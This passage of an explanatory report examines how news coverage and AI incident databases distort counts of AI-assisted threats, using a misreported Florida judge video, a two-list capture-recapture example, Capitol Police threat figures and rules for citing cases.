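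Three days later, eWeek's *AI Deepfakes Create Terrifyingly Realistic Death Threats* (2025) opened with the same case and, citing the Times, called the clip a "violent AI-generated video". It mentioned that the clip looked like Grand Theft Auto but left out the Times' explanation of how somebody had probably made it. Its first sentence also said that AI threats were so realistic that they were "fooling law enforcement", but by eWeek's own account, the police in the judge's case initially dismissed the threat and took five months to take it seriously.

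The Times article was about AI, so a writer summarising it quickly could have assumed that every example in it involved AI. A later reader who found both articles might think that two news organisations had confirmed the case, when one had misreported the other. Software that classifies stories from their text could not detect the error from eWeek's article alone. A human editor who opened the Times article should leave the video out of a list of AI incidents.

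Hsu's qualifier "most likely" also matters, because the Times did not establish for certain how the sender made the video. The case is still poor evidence of what AI adds to threats, because the sender badly frightened a judge and received a 15-year prison sentence, apparently without using generative AI.

### Which cases get counted

Like solved cases, the databases overrepresent careless makers, because arrests and trials give journalists more to report. Failed attempts are even less visible than the work of careful makers, because there is usually nothing to report when a voice-cloning service refuses a request or a victim hangs up at once.

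Famous targets get more coverage too. Mengesha and colleagues think a case is most likely to enter a database if it is dramatic, clearly involves AI and harms an identifiable English-speaking person who complains publicly. A fake of the mayor of Los Angeles meets all these conditions. Reporters may never hear about a fake of a shop manager in a small town, even if it does the victim just as much damage.

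Private victims also have good reasons to stay silent. Publicity can bring more abuse, and a person who complains about a racist recording has to tell people that it exists. Roper is a professional campaigner who is used to speaking to journalists, unlike most people who receive such pictures. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children, none of which includes a child's own account, because every one reached the databases through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform.

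The word "AI" makes a story more newsworthy. Suppose there are 10,000 ordinary threats and 100 made with AI, and journalists cover 1% of the ordinary threats and 10% of the AI threats. The news will then contain 100 ordinary threats and 10 AI threats, so AI will seem to be involved in about 9% of threats when the true figure is about 1%.

This effect may weaken as AI becomes familiar. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that public attention inflates the AI Incident Database's counts, but that routine incidents also get less coverage over time, and that underreporting is probably much the larger problem. If so, the number of recorded incidents could stay flat while the real number rises. The OECD's paper on its own data is cautiously titled *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*.

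### Estimating the missing cases from two lists

Epidemiologists can use the overlap between two incomplete lists of patients to estimate how many people are missing from both. Researchers can try the same method on AI cases.

Suppose one list has 60 cases of AI-assisted threats, another has 50, and 20 cases appear in both. Together they contain 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 different cases. The second list has found 20 of the 60 cases in the first, or a third. If it finds a third of all cases, its 50 cases must be a third of the total:

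60 × 50 / 20 = 150

On this estimate, 60 cases are missing from both lists.

The calculation assumes that being in one database doesn't make a case more likely to be in the other. That is clearly false here, since both databases depend on news coverage and, as Mengesha and colleagues note, probably share many of the same sources. Both are likely to include cases that made national headlines and will miss cases that nobody wrote about.

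Because both lists depend on the news, they overlap too much and the estimate is too small. Suppose there were really 300 cases, and the lists contained 60 and 50 of them. If the lists were independent, they would share about 60 × 50 / 300 = 10 cases. If depending on the news raises the overlap to 20, the formula gives 60 × 50 / 20 = 150, half the true number.

At best, the formula estimates how many cases reached the news. If that number is 150 and only one case in ten gets any coverage, there were 1,500 cases.

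Errors in matching have the opposite effect. If a researcher fails to match five of the shared cases because the databases describe them differently, the overlap falls to 15 and the estimate rises to 200. Reading the original stories before counting the overlap helps prevent this. Replacing one of the lists with a source that doesn't depend on journalists, such as a survey of victims or a police force's case files, would help even more.

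### What official figures record

Official counts of threats are much larger than the counts in AI incident databases. The United States Capitol Police, which protects members of Congress, reported investigating 9,474 threats and concerning statements in 2024, up from 8,008 in 2023. The 2024 figure is about 40 times the number of incidents of all kinds that the AI Incident Database recorded worldwide for that year.

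The Capitol Police total doesn't separate out cases that involved AI, so it can't show what share of threats to Congress involve AI or whether AI caused any of the increase. It also includes worrying statements that weren't crimes, so it isn't a count of true threats. Dividing the number of AI cases reported in the news by the police total would give a meaningless percentage, because journalists hear about only some of the cases that the police investigate.

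New reporting laws won't fill this gap soon. Mengesha and colleagues found that the EU's AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but doesn't require the authorities to publish the reports. California's law covers only a few leading developers and very severe events. A fake recording made by cloning a school principal's voice would be unlikely to appear in either set of reports.

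A police force could get a useful estimate of the share of threats that involve AI with fairly little work, by reading a random sample of its own threat files. If 10 of 500 threats involved AI, the share would be about 2%, with a margin of error from roughly 1% to 4%. Officers should also record what the AI did and include an "unclear" category, because they can rarely tell from a typed message whether a chatbot wrote it.

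### How to cite a case

The following rules would have prevented most of the errors described here.

- Cite the original source. If an article credits another news organisation, open that organisation's story and check that it makes the same claim. Use a database entry to find sources, not as one more confirmation.
- Give the date of the event as well as the date of the report. One entry that the AI Incident Database added in the summer of 2026 concerns an arrest in June 2021.
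- State who says that AI was involved and how they know. A cloning company's records are much stronger evidence than a target's denial. Atherton and McGregor warn editors that a detection tool's result may not be enough to call something AI-generated as a fact.
- Say what remains alleged. A lawsuit, an arrest or a settlement without an admission doesn't prove the underlying claim.
- For a total, name the database, the search terms and the date of the search, and say whether somebody has removed duplicates and hazards.

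A sentence about the Florida video that follows these rules might read: "In 2023 a judge received a video depicting her murder, and the New York Times reported in October 2025 that the video was most likely made with a video game." A case described this way would not belong in a count of AI threats.
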